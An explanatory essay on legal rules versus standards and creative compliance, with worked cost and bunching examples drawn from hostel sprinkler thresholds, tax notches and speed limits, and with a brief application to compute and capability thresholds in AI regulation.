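# Rules, standards and creative compliance: do precise obligations and AI thresholds invite gaming?

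## What are rules, standards and creative compliance?

Rules and standards are two ways of writing a legal duty. A rule is a command whose content the lawmaker fixes before people act, such as a speed limit of 90 km/h. A standard is a command whose content a judge, jury or official settles after people act, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules are generally easier to follow and check, but people can meet a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Scholars of tax and company law call this creative compliance. The same worry now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where governments and developers write duties that take effect at a numerical threshold, such as a level of chip performance or an amount of arithmetic used to train a model.

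### Speed limits as rules and as standards

The usual examples come from speed law. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, compares a 65 mph limit with a law that tells drivers to go "no faster than is reasonable". Under the limit, only the driver's speed matters, so driving at 66 mph breaks the law even on an empty road. Under the other law, a court has to examine the driving conditions and decide what speed was reasonable. The 65 mph limit is also a bright line, a rule that depends on one clear test, usually a number or a yes-or-no fact. Its threshold, the value at which the duty starts or ends, is 65 mph. Many rules are not bright lines, since a rule can depend on a dozen facts so long as the lawmaker lists them beforehand.

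In the late 1990s, Montana used both a rule and a standard to control speed on the same roads. After dark, the limits for cars were 65 mph on interstates and 55 mph on two-lane highways, according to Trucknews' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*. By day, the law required only a speed "reasonable and proper under the conditions existing at the point of operation".

The Montana Supreme Court struck down the daytime standard in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph, then ticketed him. The road was dry and almost empty, but narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and occasional frost heaves. Two juries convicted Stanko. The officer thought 85 mph was too fast but gave no opinion on what speed would have been right, and the state's attorney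 general couldn't name one either when the judges asked. They then asked how fast someone could drive a sound car, on a clear day and a dry road with light traffic, and be sure of obeying the law. He answered that it depended. About 190 officers patrolled the roads, each deciding without guidelines how fast was too fast.

The Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed provision as void for vagueness by four votes to three. Under that doctrine, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice and must not leave enforcement to the whim of individual officers. The ruling was a limited defeat for standards. It barred the state from punishing people for speed alone without specifying a speed limit, but the court noted that the state could still prosecute reckless or careless driving, which also depends on judgment.

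The attorney general asked the legislature for numerical limits, and Montana now has them. Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (2023) sets 80 mph on interstates outside the larger urban areas, and 70 mph by day and 65 by night on most other highways. A driver on a two-lane road may go 10 mph over the limit to overtake in a marked passing zone. The statute also keeps the old wording almost intact, so drivers must still go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" for the traffic, visibility, weather and road. Someone driving 78 mph on an icy interstate is under the numerical limit but may still be breaking the law. This combination of a bright line and a judgment-based test is a hybrid design.

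Korobkin treats rules and standards as the two ends of a spectrum because most laws mix the two. Laws can also move along it. If courts occasionally excuse a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital, the 65 mph limit is still a rule. If they excuse speeders often, and only after looking at everything about the case, drivers learn little from the posted number and the limit has become a standard. Precedent can move a law the other way, from a standard toward a rule. Suppose landlords must provide "habitable" apartments and a court holds that an apartment without heat fails the test. Once later courts treat that holding as settled, the "habitable" standard includes a small rule about heat. A list of factors, like the one in Montana's old statute, falls somewhere in the middle, because people can see what will count but not how much. One of the court's complaints about that statute was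 that it didn't weight the factors.

### When a law gets its content, how precise it is, and how complex

People often confuse these three properties. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguishes them, most clearly in his encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), and his definitions are the ones to keep in mind.

For Kaplow the difference between a rule and a standard is purely one of timing. A list of substances that no one may release into the water supply is a rule. A ban on releasing "hazardous substances", with the courts deciding later which ones are hazardous, is a standard. The wording alone doesn't settle which of the two a law is. If everyone knows that the courts will rely on a recent government study ranking the dangers, then the open-ended ban works almost exactly like the list, and Kaplow counts it as rule-like. What matters is how much people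 can find out before they act. (In an earlier article, Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, builds an account of costs on this difference in timing.)

Precision, in Kaplow's usage, means how finely a law distinguishes one case from another. An environmental regulation that separates forty pollutants is more precise than one that lumps them together. A law's precision is not necessarily connected to its timing. A single speed limit for every road in the country would be a very coarse rule, while a tax code is a rule-like scheme that draws very fine distinctions. Kaplow doubts that standards must be more precise than rules, even though a judge can consider anything. In an ordinary negligence case over a modest sum, nobody commissions expert studies, and the court looks at a handful of facts. A jury that had to decide from scratch how much tax someone should pay would draw far fewer distinctions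 than the tax code does.

People who complain that "precise" obligations invite gaming usually mean obligations with a sharp cutoff that everyone can see in advance. That is closer to what Kaplow calls a rule than to what he calls precision. The national speed limit, for example, is coarse, but its cutoff is as sharp as any law's could be.

Complexity comes mostly from precision, because each further distinction adds something to read, but it has other sources. Bad drafting makes a law harder to understand without adding any distinctions. Korobkin points out that exceptions make a law more complex without making it vague. If a law gives mothers custody after a divorce unless they are addicted to drugs, a competent lawyer can still say in advance who will get custody, apart from disputes over what counts as addiction. Gaming also adds complexity, because taxpayers devise complicated schemes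 to get round simple commands and drafters add provisions to stop them. Kaplow allows that the longer law may cost less overall if it persuades people to stop paying for schemes.

### The letter, the purpose and four responses to a duty

The letter of a law is the literal meaning of its words. *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, a study of how lay people judge culpability, takes this definition from Black's Law Dictionary and gives the example of a driver who parks in a disabled bay without a permit, which breaks the law whatever the driver's health. The purpose of the law, which many writers call its spirit, is what the words are meant to achieve, in this case presumably to keep the nearest spaces for people who can't walk far. A driver can violate one without the other. Someone with a freshly broken leg and no permit violates the letter but not the purpose, and the reverse is true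 of someone who has recovered completely but uses a permit that has a year left to run.

This doesn't mean that courts should always favor a rule's purpose over its wording. Schauer (1988) argues in *Formalism* that the language of a rule can, and sometimes should, restrict the people who apply it. The purpose can also be hard to establish. Legislation comes out of lobbying and compromise, so an exemption that looks like an oversight may be a concession made to get the bill passed.

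Whether people follow the letter of the law, its purpose or neither depends partly on their attitude to the law. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, the socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet (2001) describes four ways a person might respond to a tax bill. They may pay willingly (committed compliance) or grudgingly (capitulative compliance). They may evade the tax (non-compliance), for example by inventing expenses or carrying undeclared cash out of the country in a suitcase. Or, if they have enough money or know-how, they may have lawyers repackage the activity so that the tax arguably doesn't apply to it (creative compliance).

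Creative compliance and evasion have much the same effect on the treasury, which doesn't receive the money. But an evader generally needs to keep the facts from the authorities, while a creative complier can often admit every fact and argue about what the facts amount to in law. McBarnet says the typical argument is "where does it say I can't do that?" This defence protects people even when they lose, because a court may reject a tax scheme and order payment without anyone calling the taxpayer a fraud. She has elsewhere described this as a kind of fraud insurance.

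So the phrase "perfectly legal", which tends to accompany such schemes, is only a claim until a court has ruled on it. In many cases no court ever does, because the authority never contests the scheme, and the claim succeeds by default. The authority also can't punish a breach until it has won the argument that there was one. The boundary with evasion isn't always clear either. McBarnet quotes the Australian tax commissioner's remark that competition among sellers of tax schemes had left some of them "edging to the fraudulent".

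She insists that loose or clumsy drafting doesn't produce creative compliance by itself. It also takes people who treat the law as raw material and search it for gaps, exemptions they can restructure themselves to fit, and rigid definitions and thresholds. In her view, the more rigid the definitions and thresholds are, the more useful they are to these people.

### Five responses to a numerical line

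A threshold is an obvious place for that search to start. Suppose a city council requires sprinklers in every hostel with 50 beds or more. Some owners will install them and some will break the law. The rest have five other options.

1. **Do less of the regulated thing.** An owner with 80 beds closes a wing and keeps 30.
2. **Stop just short of the line.** A new hostel opens with 49 beds.
3. **Split or repackage the activity.** An owner with 80 beds puts each floor in a separate company, and now there are two hostels of 40. Repackaging can also mean changing what the thing is: British employers avoided a payroll charge by paying bonuses in shares and then, once the law had caught up with shares, in fine wine.
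4. **Change how it is measured.** The owner counts a bunk as one bed, or counts the beds in January when half of them are in storage.
5. **Argue that the line does not apply.** The owner says that the building is a block of serviced apartments, or that it falls under an exemption for charities.

The council may have wanted some of this. If it thinks large hostels are dangerous in themselves, closing the wing is a success. If it wanted sprinklers and doesn't object to large hostels, the closure is an unwelcome side effect, because the city has lost 50 beds that could have been made safe.

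Stopping at 49 beds is harder to judge. The council set the threshold at 50 knowing that 49 would be exempt, and an owner who relies on that is acting within the law. But a fire is about as deadly in a hostel with 49 beds as in one with 50, and if suspiciously many hostels have exactly 49, the sprinklers protect fewer people than the council intended. Whether to call this gaming depends on what the owner would have built without the threshold, which an inspector can't tell by looking at one hostel.

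Splitting on paper is the clearest form of creative compliance, because the same people still sleep behind the same doors and only the paperwork has changed.

Whether a questionable measurement is creative compliance or a breach depends on the details. If the council never said how to count a bunk, choosing the lower count is creative compliance, but reporting 45 beds when there are 60 is an ordinary breach. Kaplow describes a milder version in systems where people report on themselves, as they do for many taxes and much environmental regulation. He observes that when such a law draws finer distinctions, some people gather information only to learn how best to report what they did, without changing their behaviour.

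An owner who argues that the line does not apply may be right. Lawmakers write exemptions for people to use. The council would object only to a hostel that became a charity to get the exemption.

### The terms used for AI

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A law that placed duties on any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would be a bright line like the hostel rule, and a developer could respond in the same five ways. It could train a smaller model, end the run just under the threshold, divide the work into several runs, leave some of the operations out of the count, or claim an exemption. Like the number of beds, the amount of compute is a stand-in for the lawmaker's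 real concern, which here is what the model can do, and it is only a rough guide to that.

A capability test addresses the concern more directly. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and record how well it does. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the testers' effort to get the best performance the model is capable of. They can reword the instructions, give the model tools, or let it attempt the same task many times. A low score may reflect weak elicitation rather than a lack of capability.

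A safety framework is a public document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Those levels are often capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework, or sometimes a law, requires safeguards. If a model crosses a capability threshold in its developer's own framework, the developer may have promised to protect it more closely against theft, restrict who can use it, or delay its release until better safeguards are ready. If a model crosses a compute threshold in a statute, the developer may have to notify a regulator or assess the model's risks. Sellers may also need a government licence to export chips above a certain performance threshold.

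A capability threshold can be closer to a standard than a rule, even though the word "threshold" suggests a number. For example, a threshold that applies when a model "could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon" is close to a standard on Kaplow's definition, because someone has to decide after seeing the test results whether the help was serious. Under a developer's own framework, the developer usually makes that decision. The threshold becomes more like a rule if the developer announces beforehand which tests it will run and what score will count, much as the government study made the ban on hazardous substances more like a rule.

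## When does a rule serve better than a standard?

Most economic writing on this question treats it as a matter of cost. Somebody has to work out what a law requires in each kind of case, and the choice between a rule and a standard determines who does that work, when and how many times. Later writers usually start from Kaplow's 1992 article, though Kaplow notes that several of his points about legal costs and behaviour already appear in Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) and in the work of Colin Diver, who published *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* in 1983.

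### Writing, learning and applying the law

A lawmaker who wants to keep hazardous substances out of the water supply can list the banned substances, or can ban "hazardous" releases and leave the details to the courts. To write the list, somebody must first study the substances and decide how much of each is safe. The general ban lets the lawmaker skip that study, but other people have to do the work later. Under the general ban, a factory owner who wants to discharge a substance has to find out how dangerous it is and predict whether a court would call it hazardous, while under the list she would only have to look it up. If a prosecutor takes her to court, the judge has to hear evidence on the same question again.

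The lawmaker pays to write the law once, but the cost of learning it recurs each time someone looks into it before acting, and the cost of applying it recurs with each case. So a rule becomes more attractive the more often a situation arises. Kaplow's examples are dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, which many small businesses dispose of. Few of them could assess the effects on their own, and it would be wasteful for each to try. If the lawmaker wrote a rule for a chemical that hardly anyone uses, it might pay to settle questions that never arise.

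Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a rule costs 1,000,000 to write and 50 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 100,000 to write and 500 to apply. Leaving aside the cost of learning for the moment, the totals for n cases are:

- Rule: 1,000,000 + 50n
- Standard: 100,000 + 500n

The rule costs 900,000 more than the standard at the start but saves 450 on every case, so the two break even at 900,000 / 450 = 2,000 cases, when each has cost 1,100,000. With 200 cases, the standard is far cheaper, at 200,000 against 1,010,000 for the rule. With 20,000 cases, the standard costs 10,100,000 and the rule costs 2,000,000.

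The choice depends on how many cases arise before the law needs to change. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth fitting one year and cheap enough the next. A rule saying that manufacturers needn't fit it would soon be wrong, while a duty to take cost-justified precautions would suit both years. In the figures above, a rule that went out of date every 1,500 cases, and cost as much to rewrite as it did to write, would never become as cheap overall as the standard. Kaplow thinks rules can still be useful in fast-moving fields. Legislatures revise tax codes often, and people still benefit from the guidance between revisions. Change also makes it harder to predict how a court will apply a standard.

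A lawmaker who writes a rule for cases that never arise wastes at most 900,000, but one who chooses a standard for a very common situation can lose much more, unless the courts turn the standard into a rule through precedent. Kaplow objects that this route is slow. The legal system still pays to settle the question, and everyone goes without an answer in the meantime. Waiting makes sense if it brings in information, but a study commissioned at the start may well supply more than the single data point a lawsuit provides.

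### People who take advice before acting

The number of court cases is a poor guide to how often a law matters. Thousands of people may comply with a clear rule without any of them going to court. Negligence suits are common, but some concern accidents so unusual that no one would have thought to write a rule about them.

So the calculation has to include the cost of learning the law. Suppose advice costs 20 per person under the rule, because a lawyer only has to look up the answer, and 200 under the standard, because she has to predict a court's decision. If k people take advice, the rule saves another 180k, so it is cheaper than the standard whenever 450n + 180k exceeds 900,000.

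| People who take advice (k) | Court cases at which the two forms break even (n) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 2,500 | 1,000 |
| 4,500 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 0 |

With 5,000 people taking advice, the rule pays for itself even if nobody ever goes to court.

This assumes that the same people take advice under both forms, which may be wrong. In one case of Kaplow's model that the legal scholar Eric Posner analyzes in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, people seek advice about a rule but not about a standard. A person buys advice only if it costs less than she expects it to save her. Someone who expects to save 100 will pay 20 for advice about the rule but not 200 for advice about the standard. If all 5,000 people are like her, they consult lawyers under the rule and guess under the standard.

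On legal costs alone, this counts against the rule, which now carries 100,000 in lawyers' fees while the standard carries none. The break-even point rises from 2,000 cases to about 2,222. But guessing also leads to mistakes. Some people will do harm they would have avoided if they had known the law, and others will give up something harmless or pay for unnecessary precautions. If one in ten of the 5,000 guesses wrong, and each mistake costs society 2,000, the standard costs another 1,000,000 and the rule is cheaper from the first case onward. Kaplow's article stresses this effect on conduct alongside the legal costs. The effect also means that n isn't really fixed, since people who know the law tend to have fewer accidents and so end up in court less.

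These costs fall on different people. The extra 900,000 comes out of the lawmaker's budget, while much of the saving goes to the public and the courts. Kaplow, citing Diver, remarks that regulators may care more about their own costs than about private ones. Such a regulator would sometimes choose a standard even when a rule would be cheaper overall.

Posner doubts that lawmakers could make these calculations. They would need to know the price of legal advice, the cost of enforcing a standard, and the chance of an accident with and without advice, among other things. A legislature could hold hearings to find out, but it would first have to decide whether the hearings were worth their cost, then how to make that decision, and so on without end. If the hearings did supply every number, the legislature would know enough to write the rule, so it would never have a reason to choose a standard.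 Posner also finds little sign that lawmakers reason this way. Legislatures mostly copy earlier statutes or the common law. Courts tend to derive a rule from past cases when those cases agree and fall back on a standard when they don't.

This is a good reason not to expect real laws to match the model, but it weakens the advice about frequency less. A rough count of dry cleaners costs a legislature much less than a study of what their solvents do to a river, and it is often enough to tell whether the study is worth paying for.

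### Over- and under-inclusion

The calculations so far also assume that the lawmaker gets the rule's content right, but few rules fit their purpose exactly. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones, and most rules are both.

Korobkin illustrates under-inclusion with a ban on noise above 100 decibels in residential areas after 10 p.m. A man who plays his stereo at 99 decibels by an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbour, obeys the law, even though he could easily shut the window or put on headphones. Korobkin's example of over-inclusion is a rule requiring manufacturers to install a particular safety device. A firm has to pay for the device even if its product's design makes the device useless.

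In both examples the lawmaker uses an easily checked fact as a stand-in for what matters, which is sleep in one case and safety in the other. A different number would still be an imperfect stand-in. Lowering the limit to 80 decibels, for example, would protect more sleepers but also catch more parties that disturb nobody.

Sometimes the mismatch between a rule and its purpose hardly matters. A ban on leaving any rubbish in a park covers biodegradable scraps that would do no harm, but taking an apple core home is little trouble. The mismatch is more serious when the rule forbids something valuable or permits something very harmful.

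A complex rule can be tailored as finely as a standard, or more finely. Both rules and standards can be precise in Kaplow's sense, and a lawmaker willing to work out the details in advance can write many of them into the rule. The noise rule could set different limits for flats and detached houses, or measure the sound at the neighbour's window. Real courts seldom look at everything, although people often conclude that standards must fit better because courts can.

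Korobkin accepts that detail helps but thinks even a complex rule will sometimes miss facts that nobody foresaw. This seems right, and it is the best argument for leaving some decisions to judgment. Still, when a court draws a fine distinction after the event, it can only improve behaviour if people anticipated the distinction when they acted, and Kaplow points out that they often don't.

Courts also misjudge cases, so a standard can be over- or under-inclusive in practice. If drivers learn that the police often punish harmless speeds under a "reasonable speed" law, they will drive more slowly than safety requires. An official with an agenda can also bend a standard. Korobkin argues that a rule is harder to bend because an appeal court can more easily see that someone has misapplied it.

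Detail also has drawbacks, and Diver's article gives a useful way to think about them. He wants a rule to be transparent, accessible and congruent with the policy behind it. The words of a transparent rule have a settled meaning for the people who read them. People can apply an accessible rule to a real situation without great effort. A congruent rule produces the behaviour the lawmaker wants.

His example is the retirement of airline pilots. A ban on flying commercial planes after the age of 60 is transparent and accessible, but it grounds some healthy 61-year-old pilots and lets some dangerous 50-year-olds keep flying. A ban on flying by anyone who poses an unreasonable risk states the purpose directly, but a pilot can't tell from the words whether it applies to her. Tables that combined age with experience, blood pressure and many other measurements might be clear and fit the purpose well,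 but they would be tedious to use.

How burdensome complicated rules are depends on who has to use them. Kaplow gives the example of a complicated set of rules on the routes that hazardous cargo may take. Most drivers never carry such cargo and will ignore the rules. Hauliers who carry it every week will learn them, at some expense, and it is their behaviour that matters. So he doesn't take heavy spending on compliance as proof that a law is too detailed, since it may just mean that many people have a use for the detail. He is more worried about distinctions that are expensive for officials to check, because officials may have to pay for the checks in every case, including the many in which the extra detail didn't change what anyone did.

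### When only the firm knows what compliance costs

A lawmaker can commission a study of solvents, but it is harder to find out what a rule would cost a particular firm, because the firm may prefer not to say. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) examines this problem using the example of bank capital, meaning the equity on a bank's balance sheet. More capital makes a bank safer, which benefits the rest of the financial system, but the bank itself bears the cost and so tends to hold too little. In the simplest version of the model, each bank's cost of holding more capital is either low or high, only the bank knows which, and the regulator must set one requirement for all banks.

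Suppose extra capital in one bank is worth 100 to everyone else, and costs a low-cost bank 60 and a high-cost bank 180. The regulator would like only the low-cost banks to hold it. Under a rule, the regulator has to act on what it already believes. A high requirement gains 40 for each low-cost bank and loses 80 for each high-cost one, so it is worth imposing only if the regulator thinks more than two-thirds of the banks have low costs.

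With a standard, the regulator can learn about banks' costs before it fixes a capital requirement. It announces that banks must take due care and that it will look at their capital, then infers their costs from how much they choose to hold. The drawback is that some banks guess the requirement wrong. Those that held too much have wasted money, and those that held too little must raise more later, when it is more expensive.

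A standard can work well when there are many small banks, because no single bank can sway the result. It can go badly with one large bank, because standards, as Kotowski and colleagues put it, "create the possibility of strategic action that rules avoid." Suppose the bank could raise the capital now for 60 or later for 110, and the benefit is 100. If it holds little capital and waits, a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will not make it catch up. A rule would have secured the capital for 60.

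That reverses the usual worry about rules, but it concerns a different sort of gaming. The bank is trying to influence what the law will require, whereas a creative complier starts from what the law already says. The result also has limits, because even when a large firm manipulates its behaviour, the regulator may still learn enough to make the standard worthwhile. A large firm could also try to mislead the regulator during the hearings and studies that come before a rule, which the model treats as already finished.

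### Biased readers and biased judges

In the purely economic account, people are assumed to judge their legal position without systematic bias. Korobkin thinks this assumption makes standards look better than they are in some respects and rules look better than they are in others.

In experiments he cites, people read the facts of a lawsuit, played the plaintiff or the defendant, and thought the facts favoured the side they played. Under a ban on "unreasonable" noise, the man with the stereo and his neighbour will therefore often both expect to win, and more of their quarrels will reach court. This could easily change the answer in the worked example. Suppose, again leaving advice aside, that 1,500 disputes reach court under the rule, but over-confidence raises the number to 2,000 under the standard. The rule now costs 1,075,000 and the standard 1,100,000, whereas with 1,500 cases under each,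 the standard would have cost comfortably less. But the same bias also makes people less likely to give up harmless activities for fear of a vague law, because they think well of their own conduct.

Once judges and juries know that an accident happened, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. A court deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care knows that somebody got hurt, so it may blame a manufacturer whose precautions were sensible at the time. Under a rule that requires a specific safety device, the court only has to check whether the manufacturer fitted it.

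A clear number can also change what people think they owe each other. Someone who wants to be a good neighbour learns from the noise rule that 100 decibels is too loud, and turns the music down without the threat of a fine. But he may also learn that 99 is acceptable, when he might otherwise have kept it at 70.

The main argument for standards is that they can make private bargains easier. People put a higher value on things they believe they own, so a neighbour with a definite right to silence may ask more to allow a loud party than one with only an arguable claim, and the deal may fall through. Economists usually expect a clear rule to make such bargains easier, because the man who wants the party knows that he must pay his neighbour for permission.

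Korobkin concludes that lawmakers can only weigh these considerations case by case, so something like a standard governs the choice between rules and standards. That is fair in general, but the bargaining point matters much less when a law protects the public at large, because a factory can't pay a whole city for permission to pollute. In that setting, the biases of litigants and judges are mostly reasons to prefer rules.

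### People who look for a way round

The people in these models may misread the law, or break it when breaking it pays, but they mostly don't search the text for a way to do the forbidden thing under another description. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of perfect enforcement excludes the kind of rule avoidance that one of them, David Weisbach, analysed in 1999. Kaplow mainly considers laws that control harmful conduct, such as pollution and negligence. He notes that in some fields, notably tax evasion, detail fixed in advance may help people escape the law, and that some uncertainty may then be useful.

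This affects more than tax, because it changes what people use legal advice for. In the worked example, each person who took advice counted in the rule's favour, because she learned the law cheaply and behaved better as a result. Suppose she instead asks her lawyer how to keep dumping solvent without dumping anything on the list. The advice may still cost less under the rule, but that is now a drawback, because the harm continues, no case reaches a court, and the lawmaker may have to pay to rewrite the rule.

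## How do people behave near a sharp line, and near a blurred one?

Advice on how to get round a rule is worth buying only if it saves more than it costs. Economists have a fairly simple theory of when it does, which starts with the notch, a threshold where a small step across causes a jump in cost or duty. In an example from American tax law in *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013), a married couple earning $30,000 could claim a credit of 50 per cent on up to $2,000 of retirement savings. At $30,001 the rate fell to 20 per cent, so the extra dollar could cost them $600.

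### The pile below the threshold

Suppose the city council from the earlier example now requires sprinklers in every hostel with more than 100 beds. Sprinklers cost 100 thousand dollars whatever the size of the building. Each owner has a preferred size of x beds, which she would choose if there were no rule. If she runs a smaller hostel with s beds, she loses (b/2)(x − s)² thousand dollars, where b determines how quickly her losses grow. She loses little by giving up the first few beds, and more with each further bed.

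Call the threshold T and the cost of the sprinklers C. An owner who is going to pay C anyway has no reason to give up any beds. One who wants to avoid C will cut to exactly T, because that is the largest size that escapes the duty. So an owner whose preferred size is above T has two options:

- Stay at x and lose C.
- Shrink to T and lose (b/2)(x − T)².

She shrinks if (b/2)(x − T)² is less than C, which means that x is less than T + √(2C/b).

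With b = 2, C = 100 and T = 100, the loss from shrinking is (x − 100)² and the square root is 10. An owner who wanted 104 beds gives up 16 to save 100, and one who wanted 109 gives up 81. At 110 the two options cost the same, and above that everyone installs sprinklers. If there are 20 owners for each preferred number of beds, 200 hostels that would have been spread between 100 and 110 all end up at 100. Economists call this pile bunching, which means more cases just on the favourable side of a threshold than they would expect without it. Slemrod calls the empty stretch between 100 and 110 a "hole".

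A more expensive requirement widens the hole, but less than proportionately. If sprinklers cost four times as much, the range of planned sizes at which owners shrink only doubles, to 20 beds. At the original price, an owner who wanted 109 beds loses nearly as much by shrinking as the sprinklers would have cost her, and her guests still have no sprinklers.

Real data are messier than this. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied income tax notches in Pakistan, where some people just above a notch could have taken home more money and had more free time by earning slightly less before tax. Many wage earners stayed there anyway, which suggests that they couldn't easily change their hours or pay. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* adds such obstacles to the theory, and in its model the range just above a notch has fewer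 people in it but isn't empty.

### Shrinking, relabelling and complying

So far the owners can only shrink or comply. We now let them also keep all the beds and relabel the hostel at a cost of *a*, for example by putting half the building in another company's name. Each owner picks the cheapest of the three options.

If a is 36 for everyone, owners who wanted up to 106 beds still reduce their number of beds, because that costs them less than 36. Everyone who wanted more relabels, and nobody installs sprinklers. If a is above 100, nobody relabels and the result is the same as before. In practice a will vary, since some buildings are easier to divide than others, and some owners have scruples or borrow from cautious banks. The table shows what happens when a is 36 for some owners and 150 for others.

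| Preferred size | Cost of shrinking to 100 | Owner who can relabel for 36 | Owner who can relabel for 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 16 | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| 108 | 64 | Relabels | Shrinks |
| 115 | 225 | Relabels | Complies |

The effect of relabelling on the pile at 100 beds depends on the method. If owners count a bunk as one bed, a hostel that sleeps 140 can appear in the council's register with exactly 100 beds, alongside hostels that really closed rooms. If they split the hostel between two companies, it appears as two hostels of 70, well below the threshold. When a is 36 for everyone and splitting is the method, the pile falls from 200 hostels to 120, even though every larger hostel in the city is now avoiding the rule.

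So the council can't tell from bunching alone whether owners have really reduced their beds or only done so on paper, and a small amount of bunching doesn't prove that owners are behaving well. It would need a second measure that owners had no reason to adjust, such as water use or the number of guests on a given night. A researcher who assumed that all the bunching reflected real reductions would wrongly conclude that owners readily give up beds.

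When people respond to a line, there is some reason to suspect first that the change is only on paper. Slemrod has long argued that people change the timing of transactions most readily, then their accounting, and then real activity such as work and saving. He says much of the evidence fits this ordering, though no one has explained it satisfactorily. What triggers a tax is often only a proxy for what the lawmaker cares about. For example, a shopper may stock up on school clothes during a week without sales tax without changing what her children wear.

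Some responses are hard to place on either side. In 2010, one zone of Jerusalem charged a higher rate of property tax on the whole of any flat larger than 120 square metres, so crossing the line added about 1,680 shekels to the annual bill. Slemrod reports anecdotally that some people bought two smaller adjacent flats and knocked down the wall between them. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers introduced a panel truck with windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back. It was a real product, but probably a worse car than its buyers would have chosen without the tax.

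### When nobody knows exactly where the line is

The council could instead require sprinklers in "large" hostels and let a court decide afterwards which ones are large. An owner's chance of being held liable would then rise gradually with the hostel's size. The usual reference on this problem is Craswell and Calfee (1986), *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. They had addressed the same question in a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

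In the 1985 paper, someone gains B(s) from an activity at level s and causes harm of L(s) to others. F(s) is the chance that a court will find s too high, in which case she pays for all the harm. Her expected payoff is B(s) − F(s)L(s). At the level that is best for society, s*, a small increase in her activity changes that payoff by:

[1 − F(s*)]L′(s*) − F′(s*)L(s*)

The first term is positive. She may escape liability, so she doesn't expect to pay for all the extra harm, and this tempts her to do too much. The second term is negative because each extra step also makes her more likely to have to pay for the harm she was already causing, which pushes her to do too little. She undercomplies if the first term is larger and overcomplies if the second is larger.

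The second term exists only because liability jumps at the line. Calfee and Craswell also consider a rule under which a person who goes slightly too far pays only for the harm beyond the permitted level. The penalty then starts from zero, so she gains little by moving to the safe side, and uncertainty leads only to undercompliance.

The hostel example shows both tendencies. Suppose b is still 2, but the court's cut-off is equally likely to fall anywhere between 90 and 110 beds, so that 100 is still the middle. An owner whose hostel turns out to be large still pays 100. Each bed between 90 and 110 therefore raises her chance of paying by five percentage points and her expected costs by 5. She gives up beds until the last one is worth 5 to her, which happens 2.5 beds below her preferred size (treating beds as divisible). The owner who wanted 95 beds cuts to 92.5, although 95 was well within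 what the council had in mind. The owner who wanted 105 cuts only to 102.5 and accepts a 62.5 per cent chance of having to pay, whereas the sharp line would have led her to cut to 100.

The next table gives the size each owner chooses under different amounts of uncertainty. In the last column, an owner who loses in court pays 200.

| Preferred size | Sharp line at 100 | Cut-off between 98 and 102 | Between 90 and 110 | Between 80 and 120 | Between 90 and 110, payment doubled |
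|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 95 | 92.5 | 93.75 | 90 |
| 105 | 100 | 98 | 102.5 | 103.75 | 100 |
| 109 | 100 | 109 | 106.5 | 107.75 | 104 |
| 115 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 113.75 | 115 |

A little uncertainty makes people leave a safety margin. When the cut-off lies between 98 and 102 beds, the risk rises so steeply with each bed that choosing a number inside that range isn't worthwhile, so owners who wanted anything from 98 to 108 beds all choose 98. With more uncertainty, more owners respond but each responds less, because one bed changes the risk only slightly. A larger payment leads every owner in the uncertain range to choose fewer beds, including owners who were never a concern.

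Blurring the line doesn't reduce the total number of beds that owners give up. If preferred sizes are evenly spread, with 20 owners for each size, they give up 1,000 beds under both the sharp line and a blurred one with a cut-off somewhere between 90 and 110. But many small cuts harm owners less than a few deep ones, so the total harm under the blurred line is a little over a third of that under the sharp one.

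Calfee and Craswell show that an unbiased court's errors can still change average behaviour, because errors in both directions need not cancel out. In their accident example, the possible standards are spread evenly on either side of the right one, and people still take too much care unless the ideal level of risk is close to zero. People who dislike risk take even more care. When a more cautious choice also lowers the chance of punishment, and the penalty covers all the harm, the right multiplier for penalties is always smaller than the traditional one and can be less than one. The traditional multiplier is meant to make up for a low chance of punishment, so offenders with a one-in-four chance of paying would be charged four times the harm.

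Firms generally dislike blurred lines. The owner who wanted 105 beds loses 25 under the sharp line but expects to lose 68.75 under the blurred one, mostly from the risk of paying. Baker and Raskolnikov similarly find, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, that more uncertainty may move a firm's compliance slightly up or down but hurts the firm either way. They explain in their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) that this holds when larger departures from the law are more likely to draw enforcement. They think this helps explain why large corporations with good lawyers ask agencies for clear rules, even if those rules are less favourable.

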